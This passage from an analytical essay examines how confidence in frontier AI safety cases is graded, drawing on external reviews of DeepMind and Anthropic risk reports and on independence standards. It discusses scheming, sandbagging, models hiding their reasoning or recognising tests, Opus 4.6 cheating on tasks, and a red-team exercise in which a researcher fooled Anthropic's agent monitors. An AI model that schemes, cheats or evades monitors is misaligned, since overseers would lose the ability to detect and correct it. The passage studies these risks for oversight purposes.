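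They propose giving other people the opposite goal of finding faults, first inside the company and then outside it. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence are supposed to cancel out. However, the biases may not be equally strong. The developer's staff usually know the system better and have more time, so a weak challenger could leave most of the original bias in place.

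One person whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed said their company had written a safety case for each release of its product. When the company first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, around 12 of which were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and another kind of careful review might have found some of the same problems, but it suggests that confidence in the earlier cases had been too high.

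Direct measurements of confirmation bias in safety arguments are harder to find. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), a survey of safety professionals, lists it as a subject for future work. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017) reviews some evidence from software testing. In one study, people with training in logical reasoning and hypothesis testing showed less confirmation bias. Experienced professionals who were no longer active as developers or testers also showed less of it than those who still were. If the same is true of safety cases, it would be better to choose graders who have this training and do not work on the system.

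### How much one person's grade is worth

A rating of "high" from a single author shows that one informed person found the evidence convincing. None of these studies tracked graded safety claims to see how many proved true, so they don't support reading "high" as 0.95 or "medium" as 0.70. They are, however, grounds to suspect that the author has missed something. In the European air traffic case, reviewer A found half of the fallacies reviewer B found, and B found 40 percent of those A found. An author with a stake in the result may well miss more.

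Using several graders has the most direct support, though the evidence comes from only one pair of reviewers. Adding reviewer B raised the number of known fallacies from 15 to 29 in one case and from 10 to 14 in another. Shared weaknesses limit the gain, as they do with separate strands of evidence, and Bloomfield warns that even different language models may share training data.

The support for grading alone before any discussion is less direct. Two analysts separately labelled the interview transcripts for Diemert and colleagues, and agreed on average on 57 percent of the detailed labels for each passage. After discussing their differences, they agreed on 97 percent. Labelling interviews is a different task from grading claims, but discussion could easily raise agreement on grades in the same way, and a reader who saw only the final grades would not know that the graders had disagreed.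 This is a reason to record the first grades, but it does not show that grades given alone are more accurate.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two reviewers who each examined a separate branch of the argument and then criticised each other's findings. Dividing the work this way saves time and still provides a second opinion, but it doesn't show how often two people would have reached the same judgment independently.

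Written reasons make mistakes easier to correct. Reviewer A marked three fallacies in the radioactive waste case and explained each in a note, and the two reviewers later agreed that one of the three was sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues got much more informative reviews when their prompts made the models describe each problem and suggest a fix, but agreement on the ratings stayed close to chance. Written reasons therefore do not replace a second reviewer.

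If one assessor rates a strand medium and another rates it high, averaging the illustrative values gives 0.825, but nobody can tell from that number why they disagreed. The first assessor might have written that nobody ruled out sandbagging, which the developer can investigate before anyone records an upgrade.

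## What external reviews of AI safety cases found

Separate graders inside a company can catch an author's mistakes, but they share the company's interest in the answer. Since 2025, two outside groups have examined real arguments about the safety of frontier AI models. Six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning reviewed a safety case by Google DeepMind. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed a series of risk reports by Anthropic.

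An external reviewer checks whether the developer's evidence supports the developer's claims. A review can expose a fault or settle an objection, but it produces no new evidence about how the model behaves. In an external study, outsiders produce new evidence by running their own tests or taking their own measurements. METR has done both reviews and studies, sometimes in the same project.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

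An AI model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It claimed that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It then concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, since the model did poorly on proxy tests for both.

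According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. They relied almost entirely on published documents, though Google DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns, then analysed it together using Assurance 2.0. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias they expected in the case's authors.

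The reviewers praised Google DeepMind's safety case for setting out its argument, and some of its own defeaters, more openly than most public justifications for releasing a model. But they had trouble working out what it covered. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" might have meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

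It was also unclear whether anyone had used the case to decide on a deployment or it was only a research exercise. The reviewers judged the criticality to be high and held the case to the standard for a deployment decision. If Google DeepMind meant it as research, part of the reviewers' criticism is about a use it was not intended for.

Their most important objection concerns the branch about necessary abilities. They gave two examples of severe harm that happened without exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

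The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents show that a single change to a privileged system can get past ordinary controls, and a scheming model might need only one such change. Both incidents were accidents, though, so they do not show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because the Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

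For this branch, Google DeepMind cited two works to show that severe harm requires basic situational awareness, but the reviewers thought they show at most that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. Google DeepMind also promised "threat modelling and examples" to support the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. Because both branches have to hold, a weakness in this one limits confidence in the top claim even if the test results are excellent.

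### Five categories and three tests

To weigh the test results, the reviewers made the comparison behind a likelihood ratio but reported the answer in words, using five categories: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They examined the results for each ability in three ways:

- Proxy validity: whether the tasks are a reasonable stand-in for the ability.
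- Performance: whether the results robustly show that the model did poorly on those tasks.
- Transfer: how far poor results on the tasks support the claim that the model lacks the ability in deployment.

The ratings depended on how much each claim asserted.

| Ability | Claim about the tests | Claim about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate: the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Weak: the model lacks such stealth at the level that matters in deployment |
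| Situational awareness | Moderate: the model does not reliably show the specific behaviours tested | Weak: the model lacks the basic awareness that matters in deployment |

Several of the reviewers' objections help explain why the support weakens. Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best, so sandbagging remained possible. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests were less independent of each other than a reader might assume from their number. A deployed model might also have tools and accumulated context that the tested one lacked.

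The reviewers did not publish likelihood ratios with their main findings because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective, and because the pieces of evidence overlapped. A more precise calculation also would not have settled most of the dispute, which was about whether the tests measured the right thing.

Their categories describe how much the evidence should change an assessor's confidence, not how high that confidence should end up. If "weak" corresponded to a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a number invented for illustration, an assessor who started at 0.70 would reach only 0.78, well short of high confidence.

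The two reviewers who did the weighing valued it because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they found the results "not directly useful" and recommend it to other teams only if time permits. This is a weak endorsement of the scale, but separating the claim about the tests from the claim about deployment is useful with or without the five labels.

The reviewers did not assign an overall confidence level, high or low, to the top claim. In Assurance 2.0, assessors estimate confidence after they have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters, and this case had not reached that point. Google DeepMind had listed some defeaters and still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why that risk was acceptable. "Severe harm" was also undefined, so two assessors could have given different probabilities simply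 because they interpreted the claim differently.

The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the case does not justify deployment. They criticise its reliance on tests, its trust in human oversight, and its lack of evidence about the developer's processes and organisation. In the counter-case about tests, the reviewers argue from experience in other industries that behavioural tests of a model whose workings nobody can inspect cannot, on their own, support such a critical decision. If they are right, more tests of the same kind would never raise confidence in the deployment claim to high. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind changed its case in response.

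### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic began with much better access. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

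For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, and sample data from earlier tests. METR graded every major claim on whether the information was adequate, whether the analysis was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. METR could base its agreement on evidence "from other sources", so it could agree with a claim even if it considered the supporting argument weak.

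METR agreed with the overall conclusion and that each of the nine routes to sabotage in the report contributed little risk. It only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims: that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's main worry was that the model might act on misaligned goals almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning about them. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion.

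Access also proved useful when METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a set of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One assumption concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing suspicious things there, the model may learn to leave them out, and a dangerous model's reasoning will look the same as a harmless model's. Anthropic first answered that it had done a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

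Readers of the published report could not have found that mistake, but METR was still relying on Anthropic to investigate itself. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, but it spoke to only one before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model. METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

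The report improved during review. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones.

### A grade that rose in March 2026

Anthropic used nearly the same words for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose sabotage risk it called "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two editions, one assessing the text that Anthropic shared on February 11 and the other a revision from March 3. METR agreed with the overall conclusion in both, and the notable differences are in the grades for the four general claims that support it.

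| Anthropic's claim | February 11 | March 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained with current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in this model | Agree | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Agree | Agree |

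The alignment assessment tested and investigated whether the model's goals matched what Anthropic intended. The claim about training methods is the only one of the four whose grade rose. METR had objected that Anthropic's central argument dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, although dangerous goals could also come from other stages. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped this objection and raised its rating for the rigour of the analysis from "significant issue(s)" to "sufficient".

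This resembles an upgrade under GRADE, because Anthropic removed a fault that someone had identified. But METR attributes the change to Anthropic's revisions of the report, not to a new test of the model, so the better grade reflects a better argument. An assessor who had already considered the other stages of training would have had little reason to become more confident in the model.

The doubt about hidden goals remained after the revision. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model could recognise as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. On its own software tasks, for example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though the comparison is rough because the set-ups differed. METR did not consider such behaviour severe, but thought it made other undetected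 problems more plausible.

METR could agree with the top claim while remaining uncertain about this one because the top claim had other support, such as limits on what the model could do. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". A few weeks without incidents are good evidence against open misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence that a model isn't waiting for a better opportunity, since a waiting model would also avoid incidents.

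Private information sometimes both raised and lowered METR's confidence. Anthropic had published a high score for the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

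### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

Anthropic claimed that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), accepts this claim but calls the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it.

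The claim relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have had to choose that answer, even though their confidence that the model could not do the job was only 0.55. Even if all 16 employees had answered "unlikely", their confidence could therefore have been less than medium.

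At first, three participants answered that the model was likely to reach this level and two that it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result towards low risk, though the summaries it saw gave no reason to suspect strong pressure. The original review, which METR (2026) summarises separately, found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

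METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, so it removed the issue from an updated version of its review and raised its rating for the adequacy of information to "sufficient". The correction made the report more accurate, but the survey was still as weak as before.

METR also questioned the inference from the survey to the conclusion. Anthropic had argued that a model posed little risk of this kind if it could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that a model could also be dangerous if it dramatically sped up AI research while humans still chose the direction. METR said it was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough.

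METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of its own evaluations of the model and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. The records of public use in this review and the March review did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so a reviewer working before the release would have had to reach a less confident verdict.

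The confidence grade for the top claim can therefore rise without a change in the grade for the strand beneath it. METR's evidence could justify more confidence that the risk was very low, but the survey strand should have kept its original grade. A developer who wants credit for the outside evidence should add it to the case as a new strand, so that readers can see what supports the higher grade.

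### Two reviews in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic's next assessment, in August 2026, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, where it had previously said very low. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much of the argument it expressed in degrees of likelihood. One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four claims support it:

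- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the specific training processes produced it.
- It is unlikely given the alignment assessment.

Whether these four strands together justify "very unlikely" depends on how likely they are to fail together. Suppose "unlikely" means a 20 percent chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 35 percent. Multiplying the chances would give about half a percent if the strands were completely independent, but the result would be 20 percent if they overlapped completely. Some overlap is likely, because a model that recognises tests could make both the experience with earlier models and the new alignment assessment look reassuring. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that such recognition may be more common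 than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

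An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, so the speed of improvement affects how long the agreement can last. METR studied this speed in its next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which went well beyond checking an argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and analysed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

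METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's main capability index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not transfer to messier work.

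In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". The public report gave roughly the same estimate but left out much of the uncertainty.

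METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by July 15 was low. METR also thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the main index alone could not have settled whether the speed-up had reached twofold. METR's figure also covers acceleration from every cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

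Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing dated November 10, five days after METR published, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Given the timing, the outside assessment may have mattered, but Anthropic did not give it as the reason.

### What access made visible

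The two kinds of review differed more in access than in effort. One review took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about six person-months, while the Google DeepMind review took about four person-months.

| Review | Material | Time | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind case | Almost only published documents | Three months, part-time | Could comment on a draft |
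| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal data, checklist answers, one independent interview | Nearly ten weeks | Checked the text for confidential material; changed nothing |
| METR, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Three weeks | Held a veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
| METR, May 2026 | Supplementary document, survey questions, earlier private material | Seven weeks | Held a veto; redacted nothing |
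| METR, October 2026 | Internal risk report | "Relatively lightweight" | Held a veto; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| METR, November 2026 | Internal data, staff surveys, about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks | Redacted most of the key evidence |

Access to private material let METR compare what Anthropic had published with what the company knew. Through this comparison, METR learned of the pressure on the chain of thought, the flawed experiments, the missing survey answer and the more doubtful private estimate. Some of these findings suggested lower risk and others higher, but each changed how far a piece of published evidence could be trusted. The Google DeepMind reviewers could not look for such problems.

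They spent their time on what the developer had left out. They built their own model of the system, worked out their own routes to severe harm, and challenged the theory that scheming requires exceptional stealth. METR mostly worked within Anthropic's list of risk pathways, though it sometimes questioned that framework, as when it raised the danger of partial automation. In the March review, it also asked Anthropic to state explicitly that no other major developer uses Claude at scale, because the argument about sabotage at other companies would be much weaker if that were false.

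The reviewers' access did not settle whether the models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. The Google DeepMind reviewers found no proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not sandbagging, and METR repeatedly doubted whether Claude's good behaviour in artificial scenarios would carry over to real ones. The two teams had closely related doubts, although they used different methods and worked with different developers. Reading more internal documents would not have resolved these doubts. Resolving them would take new experiments, such as the investigation METR recommended into how often Claude recognises a test and how this changes its behaviour.

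A developer's power to veto publication also limits external reviews, because it creates a risk of publication bias, one of GRADE's reasons for rating evidence down. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the March and May reviews, that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders could have noticed if a review never appeared. METR also said it wanted to end general vetoes and allow only redactions.

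The terms improved in October 2026. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes an arrangement that gives six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, with no company veto over their published analysis. For the November assessment, Anthropic still had the right to redact private information. METR could share its main conclusions freely but had to leave out most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to stop other AI developers from using the information to speed up their own work. For people outside the two organisations, the strength of the finding therefore depends largely on how much they trust METR.

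### From reviewing arguments to gathering evidence

METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI model to test the company's monitors for its AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also see the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have raised the alarm almost immediately. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models.

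A reviewer could hardly have learned either of these things from a description of the monitors. The experiment gives reason to lower confidence in the monitors and to raise confidence that today's models could not exploit their weaknesses. The second inference depends on the sideclaim that a model would have to plan its attack somewhere the monitors can see. METR had already questioned a similar assumption in October 2025, suggesting that a model might not need to write down its misaligned reasoning.

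An external study can also cover several developers at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of risks from the AI agents they use internally. In this type of project, METR chooses the threat and makes its own assessment, so it matters less if a developer leaves a subject out of its own report.

The distinction between new evidence and new judgment is not always clear. METR's agreement in March and May rested partly on its own measurements of Opus 4.6, most of which it had not collected for those reviews. The Google DeepMind reviewers ran no tests of the model but found historical counterexamples that the authors had not mentioned. An assessor deciding whether to raise a confidence level can check whether each item is a new observation of the system or a new judgment about existing observations.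 Counting agreement based on the developer's evidence as separate evidence would count the same evidence twice.

### Whether any review raised a grade

The clearest example of a higher grade is METR's move from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim about its training methods. This grade measures METR's agreement with the claim, and Anthropic did not record a matching move from medium to high confidence in the version METR assessed. METR's verdict on the overall risk was "agree" both before and after the revision. The rating for the adequacy of information improved in May, after METR accounted for a miscounted survey response.

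Other findings gave reasons for less confidence. The Google DeepMind reviewers reduced the apparent strength of the test evidence and left the top claim without a grade. METR's objection about hidden reasoning left it slightly less confident in Anthropic's conclusion at the end of its first review than it would otherwise have been. Half a dozen reviews, five of them by one organisation of one developer, are too few to show whether external review tends to lower confidence. They do suggest that reviewers can reach a favourable overall verdict while seriously doubting parts of the case, so a developer cannot treat such a verdict as grounds for raising confidence in every part.

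In a different project, its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR did become more confident that the test results were not misleading, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits this increase to OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist. Such answers can rule out several explanations for a clean result at once, for example that the company had trained the model to hide an ability. Their strength as evidence depends on how likely the company would be to give the same answers if they were wrong. Anthropic's first answer about its chain of thought needed correcting, and the error was discovered only because METR asked for the details.

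## When outside evidence should be required before an upgrade

METR had no stake in Anthropic's checklist answers, but it had to rely on Anthropic to investigate them, so the company still controlled the evidence. A rule that requires outside evidence before an upgrade therefore has to specify what the evidence should be independent of.

### Four kinds of independence

Independence of organisation and funding means that the evaluator works for a different organisation and gains nothing from a favourable result. It guards against stopping tests once the results look good, or leaving out unfavourable ones. Hafver and colleagues' criterion about sources serves the same purpose. It is unclear whether an evaluator paid a fee counts as independent, because one that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient.

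An evaluator's method is independent if it measures the same thing in a different way. Two organisations that use the same weak prompts and automated grader will overlook the same abilities, so the second study adds much less than the first.

Independent data comes from new observations of the system. An outsider who regrades the developer's logs can find marking errors but learns nothing about tasks that aren't in the logs. The developer may also have trained the model on the test tasks or very similar ones, in which case only new tasks can show whether the model performs well beyond what it was trained on.

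An evaluator has independent access if it can choose for itself which model version to examine, which documents to read and which employees to interview. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case lacked this access because they worked almost entirely from what the company had published.

An internal team with its own tasks and tools can be independent in method and data but not in organisation. A university that analyses a data set prepared by the developer has the opposite combination. Which kind of independence is more useful depends on what the assessors doubt. If they suspect that weak prompts hid an ability, they need a different method, which the developer's own staff could supply. If they suspect that the developer reported only its best results, they need someone outside the developer to choose what to examine.

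### How older standards scale independence

Under IEC 61508, an assessor has to judge whether the system has achieved the safety it needs, and the assessor's minimum independence rises with the safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 requires only another person, SIL 2 another person or another department, SIL 3 another department or another organisation, and SIL 4 another organisation. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the stricter option applies if the design or the technology is new, the system is unusually complex, or the developer has little experience of similar designs. A new frontier model would usually meet at least one of these conditions.

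In IEC 61508, "another organisation" means one with separate management and resources. A large company may therefore be able to use its own assessment body, if that body is separate enough from the people who build the product.

DO-178C requires developers of aircraft software to meet some objectives "with independence", meaning that someone other than an item's author must check it. This applies to 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, 18 of 69 at Level B, 5 of 62 at Level C and 2 of 26 at Level D. The checker can be a colleague or a software tool that performs an equivalent check.

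Both standards require a more independent assessor when failure would be worse. By analogy with SIL 4, a claim that a model cannot help to build a biological weapon would need an assessor from another organisation, while a colleague could assess a claim about cooking advice. But they define independence mainly by who does the checking, so an assessor from another organisation could still rely on the developer's methods and data.

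### Rules and proposals for frontier AI

Early company policies on frontier AI made few promises about oversight by third parties or boards. METR noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that three of them expressed an intention to explore it.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they search early and find nobody qualified, in which case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This last condition comes close to a rule about confidence, because missing outside evidence counts as a reason to be less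 sure. But signing is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with EU law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require outside evaluation. It requires developers to disclose their risk practices and report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers must also include any third-party evaluations they have had done in the reports they publish before deployment, according to Particle.news in *California Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Frontier AI Transparency Law*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while public bodies gain the means to check. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation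 ecosystem.

In September 2026 the state took a step in that direction with SB 813, which sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says they must be independent of the companies they assess, but the framework is voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports.

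Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including a lack of independent verification of safety claims, statutory powers to access models, and safety evidence before release. The UK AI Security Institute tests models but relies on voluntary cooperation. The committee notes that this does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the public body and the company disagree about safety. The government had been less keen on new duties in April, when it was asked in Parliament about possible mandatory independent assessments for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan favoured regulating the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

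Anthropic has proposed stricter rules for its whole industry, which California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in *SB 813* (2026). Developers of the most advanced systems would have to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and ask questions, then publish a review that covers any disagreement with the developer's key claims. These terms deal well with organisational independence and access, but they would only allow the evaluator to use new methods and new data, not require it.

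Anthropic also lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, order reviews. This matters because managers who want to release a model have little reason to commission a review that could delay it. Access would be more independent if the trust also chose the reviewer and the questions.

OpenAI published guidelines for its own training runs on September 28, 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The procedure has several steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report:

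1. The training team writes a safety case before it starts or continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team replies.
4. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
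5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a fresh security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

A written dissent is a good defence against confirmation bias, and the duty to reply makes it harder to ignore. But the dissenter and every leader with a veto work for OpenAI. Under IEC 61508, the dissenter would count only as another person, perhaps from another department, which would not be independent enough for SIL 4. The guidelines also give auditors enough access to check the case, which could make up for that lack of independence if some of the auditors come from outside OpenAI.

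Most of these rules cover who examines the evidence and when. They don't specify which result would justify more confidence in a claim, so a developer could follow them all and still raise a grade based on a poor study.

### Seven conditions for moving from medium to high

Standards, probability theory and the reviews of real cases each supply part of a better rule. Put together, they give seven conditions, all of which a strand should meet before assessors raise its grade:

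1. **The claim is fixed beforehand.** The authors write down the claim, its threshold and the model version before the study begins. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who was writing in a personal capacity, gives the reason for this. Companies' claims about loss of control are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove, argues Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.
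2. **The assessors have named the reason for the medium grade.** Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials returns to high when someone removes the fault that lowered it. Without a named fault, nobody can tell whether the new study removed it.
3. **The study could have come out against the claim.** By Bayes' rule, a result that a dangerous model would have produced just as easily leaves confidence where it was. Moving from 0.70 to 0.95 takes a likelihood ratio of about 8.
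4. **The study is independent in the way that the named doubt requires.** This combines the criterion of Hafver and colleagues about sources with the principle in IEC 61508 that worse consequences call for a more independent assessor.
5. **The result transfers to deployment.** In Google DeepMind's case, the support weakened between the tests and deployment, and the grade that matters for a release is the one for deployment.
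6. **No serious defeater is open.** As in Assurance 2.0, assessors settle objections first, including any that the new study itself has raised and any unfavourable results from other studies.
7. **The grade has an expiry date.** OpenAI undertakes, under EU rules, to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if further training or new integrations raise the risk, according to Blockport, in *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A confidence grade should lapse on the same terms.

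A good score on one condition cannot compensate for failing another. For example, if a trial tests the wrong kind of user, making it ten times larger does not help.

Under the fourth condition, outside evidence is necessary if the named doubt is about the developer, such as its commercial interest or its choice of what to report, because further internal work cannot remove that doubt. Outside evidence is also necessary if failure would be catastrophic, because assessors then have to allow for mistakes that nobody inside has thought of. If the only doubt is that the developer ran too few trials, and the stakes are modest, the developer can run more itself.

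The committee's point about disagreement suggests that when the developer's results support a claim and an outsider's do not, the disagreement is an open defeater. The grade should then stay at medium or fall until someone explains the disagreement.

### One strand and two studies

In the novice example, the strand still at medium confidence is the match between tests and deployment. The developer's tests lasted one day and used simple tools, while real users have months and can download any tools they like. Suppose the assessors, who start at 0.70 confidence, define the claim to be that fewer than one in ten novices could complete the attack with the model's help, given four weeks and current attack tools.

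The table describes two hypothetical studies. Nonprofits that receive no money from the developer run both, and in each study none of the 40 novices succeeds.

| Condition | Upgrade earned | Upgrade refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claim fixed | Both sides sign the wording before recruitment starts | The developer adds "within one day" after seeing the result |
| Reason for medium | The study replaces short tests and simple tools, the named weakness | The study leaves both in place |
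| Could fail | Both sides agree that one success would block the upgrade and that several would lower the grade | The nonprofit only regrades logs, so it could find only marking errors |
| Independence | The nonprofit recruits the novices, builds the target network and picks the model version | The developer chose the novices, the tasks and the logs |
| Transfer | Four weeks, current tools, safeguards switched off | One day, simple tools, safeguards on |
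| Defeaters | Further training on attack tasks uncovers no hidden ability | Nobody looks for sandbagging |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if the model or its tools change | None |

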